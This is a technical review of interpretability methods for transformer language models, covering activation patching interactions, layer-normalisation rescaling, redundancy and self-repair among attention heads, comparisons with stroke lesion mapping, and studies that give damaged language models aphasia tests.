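Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching results usually contain a third part besides the two parts of the total effect described so far. This third part depends on the component and the rest of the network together.

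Let a be the original prompt, a′ the other prompt, and M(a) the component's output on a. Y is a measure of the right answer, such as the difference between two logits, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its value when the network runs on a with the component's output taken from a′. The two directions of patching then measure

- Noising: N = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Denoising: D = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

and the interaction is N − D. In causal terms N is the "natural indirect effect" and D the "pure indirect effect". "Indirect" here refers to the route from the prompt to the answer through the component, so it includes what was called the component's direct effect above.

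A toy network shows how far N and D can diverge. Two components, A and B, feed into its output, which is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

| How A and B combine | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Transformers are prone to such interactions because the residual stream always provides a way round the patched component. The component has its output from one prompt, the stream around it has signals from another, and the later layers combine the two non-linearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

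|N − D| ≤ ‖change in M‖ × ‖change in the stream around M‖ × C,

where C is the greatest curvature of the later layers' response. If that response is a straight-line function, C is zero and the interaction disappears. It also shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations.

Ranking attention heads by N and by D gave nearly the same order on a grammar task whose prompts differed in a single word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, where the other prompt used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task about comparing years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

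One Name Mover in GPT-2 small had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575 logits, but a noising effect of only 0.294. A study that used noising alone would have ranked it twelfth. The interaction (noising minus denoising) was −2.281. Denoising can also miss heads that contribute. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. The corrupted prompt contained no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gave later heads no usable signal.

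The effect of a group of heads can also depend on whether other heads are intact. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, whereas patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact but reduced it by 1.08 after the circuit was patched.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against trying to eliminate interactions. An exact correction would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in a large network, and the size and sign of an interaction are themselves informative. Patching in both directions takes less computation and shows which heads' effects depend most on the rest of the network.

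Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked a narrower question: does a Name Mover's effect stay the same after an S-Inhibition head changes? Patching one head at a time generally can't answer this, because it never produces all the necessary combinations. They forced the outputs of both heads and calculated

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

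where u and v are replacement outputs for the S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover, and 0 stands for the original output. T is zero if the two effects simply add up. In the median run, its typical size was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small values.

This is consistent with the large interactions above. Kadu and colleagues forced the Name Mover's output, which blocked the path through its queries, where the S-Inhibition heads have their main effect. Their result means that the two outputs combine almost additively after that point, not that the heads work independently.

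### How normalisation spreads the damage

Even when every later head and feed-forward block is frozen, removing a component can still affect the output indirectly in one way, through layer normalisation (or RMSNorm, a simpler version). Before each block, and again before the final prediction, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a component changes that size, and so rescales what all the other components have contributed.

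Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head whose output affects only the final normalisation. If z is the logit of the right answer, d the change in the head's direct contribution, and S and S′ the divisors before and after the ablation, then

change in z = (S/S′ − 1)z + (S/S′)d.

Suppose z is 15, the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The second term is −0.51, but the first is +0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, which makes the head's neighbours appear to have compensated even though their outputs did not change.

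The replacement value affects how often the divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

The remedy is to save the divisors from the intact run and reuse them in the ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this while searching for heads that become more important when others are removed. With the divisors frozen, its score for identifying the known backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. Those heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the remaining heads fell below zero. Rescaling had evidently made many uninvolved heads appear to respond.

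Another option is to use a network without normalisation. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model, which raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03 nats. A component's direct effect on the logits can then be calculated exactly. But the edited model is a different network, so findings about it still need to be checked in the original.

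### When to adjust for a shared pathway

In stroke research, tract damage can be a confounder because the same artery may supply both the tract and the region being studied. In a network, the experimenter removes only the chosen component, so any change downstream is a consequence of the ablation, and the pathway is a mediator. Adjusting for the pathway then estimates how much of the component's effect doesn't pass through it, whereas in patients the adjustment can remove a bias. The exception is an ablation that damages several components together, such as the removal of a whole layer or the faulty code that deleted a little of every head. The components' effects are then confounded, as in patients, and the solution is to remove the components separately.

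Researchers should make no adjustment if they want to predict what the network will do without a component, because the later components and the normalisation will respond to its removal in practice. To find out what a head contributes to the prediction by itself, researchers should freeze both.

Freezing later components blocks too much when they are part of the mechanism. If the Name Movers were frozen, the S-Inhibition heads would appear to hardly matter, because their main route to the answer would be blocked. Path patching is better here because it blocks every connection except the one being studied.

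Subtracting the load can also remove the effect a researcher wants to find. The subtraction is reasonable when the claim is that a head matters more for one task than for others. But if the target and the unrelated tasks all require the network to retrieve a name from earlier in the text, a head that does the retrieving will have an excess near zero. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help networks to generalise, which would make the shared components worth studying in their own right. The researcher should then claim that the head performs an operation many tasks need, and use the losses on those tasks as evidence.

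## Redundancy and self-repair: when removing one part shows nothing

Subtracting the load can hide a component's contribution, but so can the ablation itself. If another component can do the same job, removing the first may leave the loss unchanged, and a researcher who tests no further will wrongly conclude that the removed component does nothing.

### Two parts, either of which is enough

Suppose A and B can each do a job alone, so a score drops by 20 points only when both are missing. Write L for the loss:

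- L(A missing) = 0
- L(B missing) = 0
- L(both missing) = 20

The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the single losses don't account for:

I = L(both) − L(A) − L(B) = 20 − 0 − 0 = 20.

Noising minus denoising, the interaction in the previous section, has the same size here but the opposite sign.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. A part's Shapley value is the average extra loss when it is removed, taken over every possible order of removing the parts one at a time. If removing either A or B alone causes no loss but removing both causes a loss of 20, each part adds 0 when removed first and 20 when removed second, so each has a Shapley value of 10. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the same idea to stroke and mentions doubts about the reliability of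 single and double dissociations.

You can't tell from a Shapley value of 10 how the two parts work together. In 1998, Godefroy and co-workers described four basic relationships between damaged regions and deficits, which they called brain modes. *Revisiting 'brain modes' in a new computational era* (Toba and colleagues, 2020) added a fifth, mutual inhibition. The table gives an example of each.

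| Brain mode | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicity: only A matters | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Equivalence: damage to either causes the full deficit | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 10 and 10 |
| Association: only damage to both causes a deficit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 and 10 |
| Summation: each adds to the deficit | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 and 10 |
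| Mutual inhibition: damage to one cancels damage to the other | 20 | 20 | 0 | −40 | 0 and 0 |

This scheme calls redundancy "association". Its Shapley values are the same as those for summation and for equivalence, where the job needs both parts. With mutual inhibition the values are zero, although losing either part alone lowers performance by 20 points. Mutual inhibition has a precedent in animal work, where, Seghier and Price recall, Karl Lashley saw deficits that a further lesion could reverse. Because Shapley values do not show all these differences, anyone who reports them should also report the losses from removing each part alone and both together.

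Areas described as redundant may not be true backups for each other. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* used the real lesions of 581 patients to simulate deficits from pairs of "redundant" areas. In one version, a patient had a deficit only if both areas were damaged beyond a threshold (association). In the graded version, the score was the average of how intact the two areas were (summation), so losing one whole area halved the score even if the other was intact. Success on the graded pairs is therefore no evidence that a method can find a true backup.

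### A real effect that volume control erases

If A and B are instead redundant, each of the hundred patients with strokes near them loses 20 points only if both areas are damaged.

| Damage | Patients | Lesion volume | Points lost by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither area | 40 | 10 ml | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 40 ml | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 40 ml | 0 |
| Both areas | 40 | 70 ml | 20 |

An uncorrected map compares the 50 patients who have damage to A with the 50 who don't. In the first group, 40 patients lost 20 points each, so the group's average loss was 16 points. Nobody in the second group lost any. Damage to A therefore appears to lower scores by 16 points, and so does damage to B.

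That answer is reasonable, because if A had survived in those 50 patients, 40 of them would have kept 20 points each. In the original example, the arteries made a harmless area appear to cause the deficit, but here they are useful because they so often destroy both areas at once. If damage to A and damage to B were independent, with each still affecting half of the patients, the apparent effect would fall to 10 points. If no stroke ever damaged both, it would be 0, as it is when a researcher ablates network components one at a time.

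Now add lesion volume as a covariate, so that the regression compares patients whose lesions are the same size:

1. Nobody with a 10 ml lesion has damage to A, and everybody with a 70 ml lesion does, so neither group allows a comparison.
2. Among the 20 patients with 40 ml lesions, 10 have damage to A and lost 0 points.
3. The other 10 have damage to B instead and also lost 0 points.
4. The estimated effect of damage to A is 0 − 0 = 0, and the same goes for B.

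The regression attributes the whole deficit to volume, at about a third of a point per millilitre. Regressing volume out of the scores also reduces the estimated effect of both areas to exactly 0. Direct total lesion volume control, which divides by the square root of volume, leaves each area with an apparent effect of 13.7 points. The adjustment that earlier made harmless damage look protective can therefore also erase a true effect.

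Adding the product of A and B to a regression without volume would recover the truth, as it would for the two interchangeable heads in the regression on random ablations, but only if the researcher suspects the right pair. *Connectomic stroke lesion measures provide no benefit over basic spatial lesion features* calculated brain modes for all 4,371 pairs of 94 regions. The connectomic measures did not improve predictions of overall outcome after stroke. This isn't strong evidence that redundancy is rare, because overall outcome combines many abilities, and a flexible model can learn some interactions from the basic spatial features.

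### Degeneracy and recovery in patients

Neurologists use the term degeneracy when different sets of regions can support the same ability. Seghier and Price stress that people can differ in which set they use even before a stroke. Suppose half of all people rely on region X to name pictures and the other half on region Y. Losing X then lowers naming scores by 20 points in half of the patients and has no effect in the rest. The average loss is only 10 points, and the losses vary much more between patients, so a map may miss X altogether. A multivariate model doesn't solve this, because two patients with identical lesions can have different deficits.

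Seghier and Price also discuss the biologist Paul Grobstein's argument that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour, by showing that the behaviour survives with only that circuit left, but can't prove it necessary. They agree when the relationship between lesion and deficit depends on time, context or the individual. When it doesn't depend on these, they think lesions can sometimes establish necessity.

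Aphasia can lessen greatly in the months after a stroke. Forkel and Catani (2018), in *Lesion mapping in acute stroke aphasia and its implications for recovery*, assessed 18 people with aphasia on admission for a left-hemisphere stroke, and 16 of them again six months after the stroke. On a scale where 100 means no aphasia, the individual scores of those 16 average 43.5 on admission and 85.7 at follow-up. All 16 improved, including a 44-year-old woman with Broca's aphasia whose score rose from 6.0 to 92.2. A lesion map based on the later scores would show where damage had lasting effects, but could miss regions that had mattered a great deal in the first week.

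Some of this improvement comes from surviving tissue that recovers as swelling subsides and blood flow returns, rather than from other regions taking over. For the rest, *The Role of the Right Hemisphere White Matter Tracts* (Kourtidou, Kasselimis and colleagues, 2021) summarises a sequence seen in earlier brain scans. Activity in the surviving language areas on the left is very low at first. The matching areas on the right then become more active, and later the balance shifts back to the left.

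Researchers disagree about what right-hemisphere activity does. Some link it to successful therapy and others to poor performance. It may also reflect general effort, because a damaged language system makes any task harder. Kourtidou and colleagues favour the view that the right hemisphere compensates for the damage. In 25 people with long-standing aphasia, language scores correlated with the condition of three right-hemisphere tracts when damage on the left was limited, but with only one when it was extensive. However, the patients' right hemispheres may have differed before their strokes.

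A direct test would be to disrupt the right hemisphere after recovery and see whether language fails again. Researchers cannot give patients a second lesion to test this, but they can easily remove another part of a neural network.

### Repair within a single pass

Self-repair in a network can use only connections that existed before the ablation, so it resembles degeneracy more than it resembles recovery after a stroke.

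Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. When they removed the Name Movers, the attention heads that copy that name to the output, other heads did more of the copying. They called these backup Name Movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while a model recalled facts and found that later layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. One mechanism involves feed-forward blocks that normally erase part of what earlier components write. When an earlier component is missing, these blocks erase less, which offsets part of the loss.

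Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on average, but it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

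Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to rescaling by normalisation. Small groups of erasing neurons also contributed, though the neurons differed between prompts. It is still unclear why training produces self-repair, and they offer only a speculative explanation.

### Removing the main heads to find their backups

Gong and colleagues' *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes finding the components responsible for repair by removing the main components first and then checking which others have become more important. Its main test uses the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and eight backups that earlier research had documented.

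The task is again to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The table shows how much the heads directly add to the margin before and after removing the Name Movers.

| Logits | Intact network | Without Name Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
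| Margin of the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The Name Movers contribute 2.52 logits to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backups' contribution nearly triples, rising by 1.11 logits, and the other 133 heads together gain 1.17. The documented backups therefore provide only about half of the compensation from attention heads. Part of the rest may come from heads that normally lower the correct name's score. One known head of this kind was repeatedly among the eight whose direct contribution rose the most.

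Removing both groups shows how much the network depends on them. Removing the Name Movers lowers the margin by 0.28 logits, removing the backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits. Their Shapley values are 0.64 for the Name Movers and 0.66 for the backups, so by this measure the backups matter about as much as the heads they replace. About half of the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed.

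To score the candidates, Gong and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Run the intact network and save the logits and the probability p(t) of every possible next token t.
2. Remove each candidate alone and record v, the resulting change in the logits.
3. Remove the main heads together, and use the logits of this damaged network as a new baseline.
4. Remove each candidate from the damaged network as well, and record the further change.
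5. Convert every change into a size, E(v) = Σ p(t)[v(t) − v̄]², where v̄ is the average of v weighted by p.
6. Subtract the candidate's size in the intact network from its size in the damaged one.

For small changes, E is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A head that matters equally in both states scores 0, however important it is, and a backup head scores high. The method doesn't require the right answer to any prompt. With 141 candidates, it takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run.

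### What the two propositions prove

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the network is intact. Their proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are missing. Two other components, b and n, both normally have an activation of 1. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is a fixed change in the logits and n has no influence at all. In the intact network, q is 1, so b is multiplied by 0. Removing b or changing it slightly then has no effect, exactly as with n. Once the main components are gone, q is 0 and the formula becomes base + bw, so removing b deletes the whole contribution w.

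This rules out any score based only on a component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact network. Relationships between components, such as two heads that tend to be active together, could still provide clues.

The other proposition is that when the main set S is removed, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S. In the example of A and B, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 20 once A is gone, so their interaction is 20. With three main heads, a candidate has seven interactions: three with single heads, three with pairs and one with all three. The method measures only their sum, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel out.

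### How well it finds known backups

Gong and colleagues summarise each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
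| Removing each head after the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Activity that varies with the Name Movers' activity, intact network | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact network | 0.96 |

Subtracting the intact effect alone raises the AUC from 0.758 to 0.941, because without it, heads that were already important in the intact model also rank high. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the best gradient-based score, its AUC rose to 0.938.

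Because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still places many non-backups near the top. The eight highest-ranked heads included four backups, and the top 20 included about six. The last two rows of the table show that the intact network contains good evidence of which heads are backups. The attention score requires knowing what a Name Mover does, but the activity score requires only the list of Name Movers, which conditional co-ablation also needs.

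Gong and colleagues argue that heads with similar activity are not necessarily the right backups. To test this, they removed the Name Movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The margin differed by 0.99 logits for heads ranked by conditional co-ablation and 1.79 for heads ranked by similar activity, which supports their argument. Random sets of eight differed by 1.24, so conditional co-ablation was only modestly better than chance on this measure. Its advantage is clearer for the full distribution over next tokens, where the divergence was 0.17 nats, compared with 0.47 for random sets.

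As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other heads in place of the Name Movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in how much their removal hurt task performance, how much it changed the output, and how deep the heads were in the network. When they removed these sets, the AUC for finding the backups was only about 0.40. A disturbance of that size is therefore not enough by itself to make the backups more important.

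They also tested whether the heads do the repairing by removing the Name Movers and freezing other heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits, and freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, though those results varied widely.

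Testing on the eight backups could be circular, because earlier researchers had identified them partly by removing the Name Movers, which favours a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact network's attention patterns, weights and direct contributions. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for similar activity.

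### Beyond one circuit

Nobody has a comparable list of known backups for other models, so the evidence there is less direct. Gong and colleagues studied eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They treated the four strongest induction heads in each model as the main set, then removed ten more heads chosen by each method and measured the total damage to the model's ability to continue repeated sequences.

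Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times in Qwen2.5-7B. But it did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five of the eight. The average across families was 6.70 times the random damage, slightly below the 6.86 for the best gradient-based score from the intact network. This test measures damage without distinguishing dormant backups from heads that were important from the start, so it can't show that the method finds backups in these models.

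In another test, Gong and colleagues removed one of four kinds of main heads from GPT-2 small, then measured how much repair each head performed by freezing it. The method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was 0.12, which is better than chance but too weak to identify individual heads reliably.

The method also requires the researcher to know at least part of the main set in advance. Using only one of the three Name Movers was enough to give an AUC of 0.94. Including irrelevant heads does more harm than leaving out relevant ones. Adding one irrelevant head to the three Name Movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

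Other researchers have looked for redundancy without starting from such a list. Gong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Hang Chen and colleagues that standard circuit searches can miss OR-like paths, in which either of two components is enough. Chen and colleagues therefore combine noising, which misses both components, with denoising, which detects them. Donald Ye (2026) reports that redundancy between layers can invert importance rankings, and joint ablations like Ye's can expose that redundancy.

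### What to do when an ablation changes nothing

A null result is evidence only that the network can do the task without the component when everything else is intact, on the prompts tested and with the replacement value used. The component may still contribute when it is present. For example, the Name Movers supply nearly all of the margin in the intact network, yet removing them has little effect.

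In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the input numbers while leaving the network intact. The models often still gave the right answer. Accuracy, averaged over the layers tested, stayed close to normal even when all eight heads in a single layer were removed. Garg and Beck conclude that this recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The null result doesn't rule out that recovery depends on heads in several layers that compensate for one another. An average can also hide an exception, since a drop of 30 percentage points in one layer out of ten lowers the average by only 3.

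Before calling a component unimportant, a researcher can take these steps:

1. **Check that the test could detect a loss.** Use a continuous measure, report the range of effects that the data allow, and include a component whose removal is known to do harm.
2. **Compare the total effect with the direct effect.** If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something is compensating. Reuse the intact network's normalisation divisors to see whether rescaling explains it.
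3. **Look for partners.** Good candidates are components with the same attention pattern, with similar activity, or with high conditional co-ablation scores.
4. **Remove the component and its likely partners together.** Calculate the interaction and compare it with the interaction for control partners of the same type, number and depth.
5. **Freeze the partners.** Remove only the original component and hold the partners at their normal outputs. If the loss now appears, their response was hiding it.
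6. **Repeat with the larger set.** Add the partners to the removed set and search again. Stop when no candidate gains more importance than the controls do, or when unrelated tasks start to fail.

If a component's direct and total effects are both near zero, it may be a dormant backup, so it is still worth testing after removing the components it might replace.

Joint ablation is worth the effort for testing claims that a component plays no part in an ability, or that removing it has removed the ability from the network. It is unnecessary when the only question is how the network will perform without that one component. For example, someone who wants to make a model smaller benefits when a backup takes over for a removed component.

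Testing every combination is feasible only for the smallest sets. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to remove each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and run 48 prompts, or about 0.02 seconds per head. At that speed, testing all 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes, and all 487,344 sets of three would take under three hours. But the Name Movers and documented backups together number eleven, and testing all of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size would take about six million years.

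Testing only pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of three heads can do a job, removing one or two of them has no effect, and the loss appears only when all three are removed. Sampling has a similar weakness. In a regression on random ablations that remove each head 5% of the time, a particular set of eleven heads would be removed together in only about one in 2 × 10¹⁴ runs.

Calculating Shapley values exactly has the same difficulty, since it requires the loss for every combination. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* examined 41 brain areas, which have about 2.2 trillion combinations, but it had 581 patients. It used a model trained on those patients to predict the scores for combinations that none of them had. Such estimates depend on predictions for damage that strokes may never cause. In a network, researchers can at least test the most important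 combinations, and they should list them alongside a null result so that readers know which backups it rules out.

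## Language models given aphasia tests after damage

An ablation study usually reports how much worse a network does on a task. Aphasia tests also record the kinds of mistakes, which can then be compared with those of patients. In 2026, several groups gave these tests to language models they had damaged, and they disagree about how closely the models resemble people with aphasia.

Most of the naming results come from the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 pictures. For a picture of a cat, "dog" is a semantic error, "mat" is a formal error (a real word that sounds similar), and "rat" is a mixed error because it is related to "cat" in both meaning and sound. Other wrong responses are classed as unrelated words, neologisms (invented words) or no response. The error profile is the share of responses in each category, including correct answers.

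### Finding a damaged model for each patient

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to reproduce the error profiles of 278 people with aphasia. They used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts pictures and text, and left the part that processes pictures intact. They multiplied some of the weights in one of the language model's 40 layers by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage, since between 18% and 31% of the affected weights change sign. They made 50 random draws for each of 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and amount of noise, which produced 200,000 damaged models.

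A model matched a patient on a category if the difference between their totals was no larger than the usual difference between one person's totals on two sittings of the test. For 97.8% of patients, the best of the 200,000 models matched at least six of the seven categories, and for 79.5% it matched all seven.

Much of this success comes from the size of the search. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best setting but took the median over its 50 random draws, the share of patients with six matches fell to 55.8%. When they tried only five randomly chosen settings per patient, the share was 34.9%, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles in which the total for each category was drawn independently. If five matches were enough, the damaged models did no better than the artificial profiles (62.7% against 63.4%). The models' combinations of errors therefore resemble those of patients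 somewhat more than chance combinations do, but the advantage is much smaller than the figure of 97.8% suggests.

The model's main failure was that it made too few formal errors. They never exceeded about 3.5% of its responses when averaged over layers, or 8.4% in the most susceptible layer, whereas the average is 38% in patients who make mostly formal errors. The type of damage also affected how often the model matched patients. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, noise gave at least six matches for 80.7% of them in an average set of random draws, compared with 56.2% and 54.2% for two versions of setting weights to zero.

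### From a model's errors to a predicted lesion

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, asked where a patient who made the same errors as a damaged model would have brain damage. They added the same kind of noise to single layers of LLaVA 1.6, and tested it on picture naming and on ten sentence-completion and question items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. The procedure has five steps:

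1. For each of 24 brain regions, fit a linear regression that predicts from a patient's error profile how much of the region the patient has lost. They had 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentence completion.
2. Enter the damaged model's error profile into the regressions to obtain a predicted lesion.
3. Find the five patients whose error profiles are closest to the model's, and average their real lesions.
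4. Correlate the predicted lesion with this average across the 24 regions.
5. Compare the result with the correlations for 2,000 random sets of five patients.

Correlations were higher with the closest patients than with random ones in 1,333 of 1,987 naming conditions (67.1%) and 1,522 of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions (68.3%). The gains were small, with a mean of 0.013 and a median of 0.073 for naming, and a mean of 0.071 and a median of 0.081 for sentence completion. The gap between the mean and median for naming implies that conditions below the random baseline fell short of it by more, on average, than the others exceeded it.

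A realistic error profile from any source could produce this result. The predicted damage to region j is

Lⱼ = aⱼ + Σ bⱼₖeₖ,

where eₖ is the share of responses in category k. The language model supplies only the shares eₖ. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼₖ come from the patients, and the final regressions used all of them, including the five in the comparison.

Suppose that patients who make mostly semantic errors tend to have temporal lesions, and patients who make mostly sound-based errors tend to have frontal ones. If an error profile invented by rolling dice has mostly semantic errors, the regressions will predict a temporal lesion. The five patients with the closest profiles will mostly have temporal lesions, while five random patients will have a mixture. The invented profile will therefore beat the random baseline, even though it didn't come from a language model.

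Fitting the regressions to one group of patients and drawing the five patients from another would remove the overlap, but the dice would still do better than chance as long as errors predict lesions at all. Errors predicted lesions modestly, explaining at most 26% of the variance in damage to any region among patients left out of the fitting. The missing control is a set of invented profiles with the same range of errors, passed through the same five steps. The results would be evidence about the model only if the damaged model's profiles matched better than the invented ones.

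Fridriksson and colleagues also found that conditions with many semantic errors predicted more damage to the ventral stream, a set of regions linked to meaning, while conditions with many sound-based errors predicted more damage to the dorsal stream, which is linked to speech production. They acknowledge that this pattern in the regressions may have come from the patients. Because the regressions are linear, made-up error profiles would show the same contrast if they contained the same errors.

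The p-values, all below 10⁻²³, are also far too small. The binomial test treats the conditions as independent, but neighbouring settings damage the same layer in nearly the same way, and every naming comparison uses the same 214 patients. Many sentence-completion conditions could easily share a profile because the task has only ten items. With thirty independent conditions, 67% would be significant at the 5% level, but it is unclear whether the 1,987 conditions contain even that much independent information.

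The supplement describes corrections for the number of tests but no control for lesion volume. Correlating across regions does not account for a lesion's overall size, but large strokes tend to cover the same regions, so a profile typical of severe aphasia can match for that reason alone. Three of the 24 regions are white-matter tracts, but each region has its own regression, so the predictions do not separate damage to a tract from damage to the surrounding cortex.

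Fridriksson and a co-author own stakes in two companies, NXTLLM and ALLT.AI, that hold patents related to the method. Yang and colleagues list ALLT.AI as an affiliation of two authors, including Fridriksson, but declare no competing interests.

### Syndromes or symptoms

Other studies have tried to reproduce whole syndromes. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense, and comprehension is poor. They used OLMoE, which has 64 alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. For comparison, they used OLMo, a related model with ordinary feed-forward blocks.

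To find components linked to each syndrome, the researchers trained copies of the models on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's. They ranked the components by the size of their weights multiplied by the training gradients. They then damaged up to 2% of the components in the original models, starting with the highest-ranked, by zeroing their outputs or replacing their weights with random numbers.

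The test was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery. It gives a total from 0 to 100, the Aphasia Quotient, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of about one point was enough for a model's score to count as aphasia. Scores fell as the damage increased, and damaging the selected components lowered them more than damaging the same number of random ones.

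These totals cannot show that the damage reproduced either syndrome. The quotient combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a patient with poor speech and good comprehension can have the same total as one with the opposite pattern. Separate scores for the four parts would have been more informative. As the damage to OLMo increased, the results for the two kinds of damage became almost the same. The direct evidence for distinct syndromes consists of answers to one question, "How are you today?". OLMoE answered "Yes" after Broca damage, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after Wernicke damage. A classifier assigned 80–95% of outputs to the intended syndrome, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the damaged models.

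Roll and colleagues object to matching by syndrome in general. People with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms, and choosing the syndrome a damaged model resembles most always produces a match, however poor the resemblance. They therefore recorded 21 symptoms separately. They damaged seven kinds of weight matrix, four in attention and three in the feed-forward blocks, in every layer of five models with about 1 billion parameters. This produced 112,426 answers to 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which symptoms each answer showed.

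Damage to attention caused about as many symptoms per answer as damage to feed-forward blocks (1.35 and 1.45), but in different proportions. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points. It was 3.21 points after Roll and colleagues removed differences in the overall rate of symptoms, and 4.60 when they compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms.

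The difference seems to be real but small, about as large as the effect of increasing the damage by one step, such as from 25% to 50% of the weights. A classifier given the profile of a single lesion correctly identified the kind of damaged component only 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scoring a subset of the answers with a second model showed a difference of similar size, but in different symptoms.

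The difference was much larger in the comparison with patients. The table shows the average rate per symptom in stories told by people with and without aphasia and in connected text written by the models.

| Symptoms | Intact models | Damaged models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
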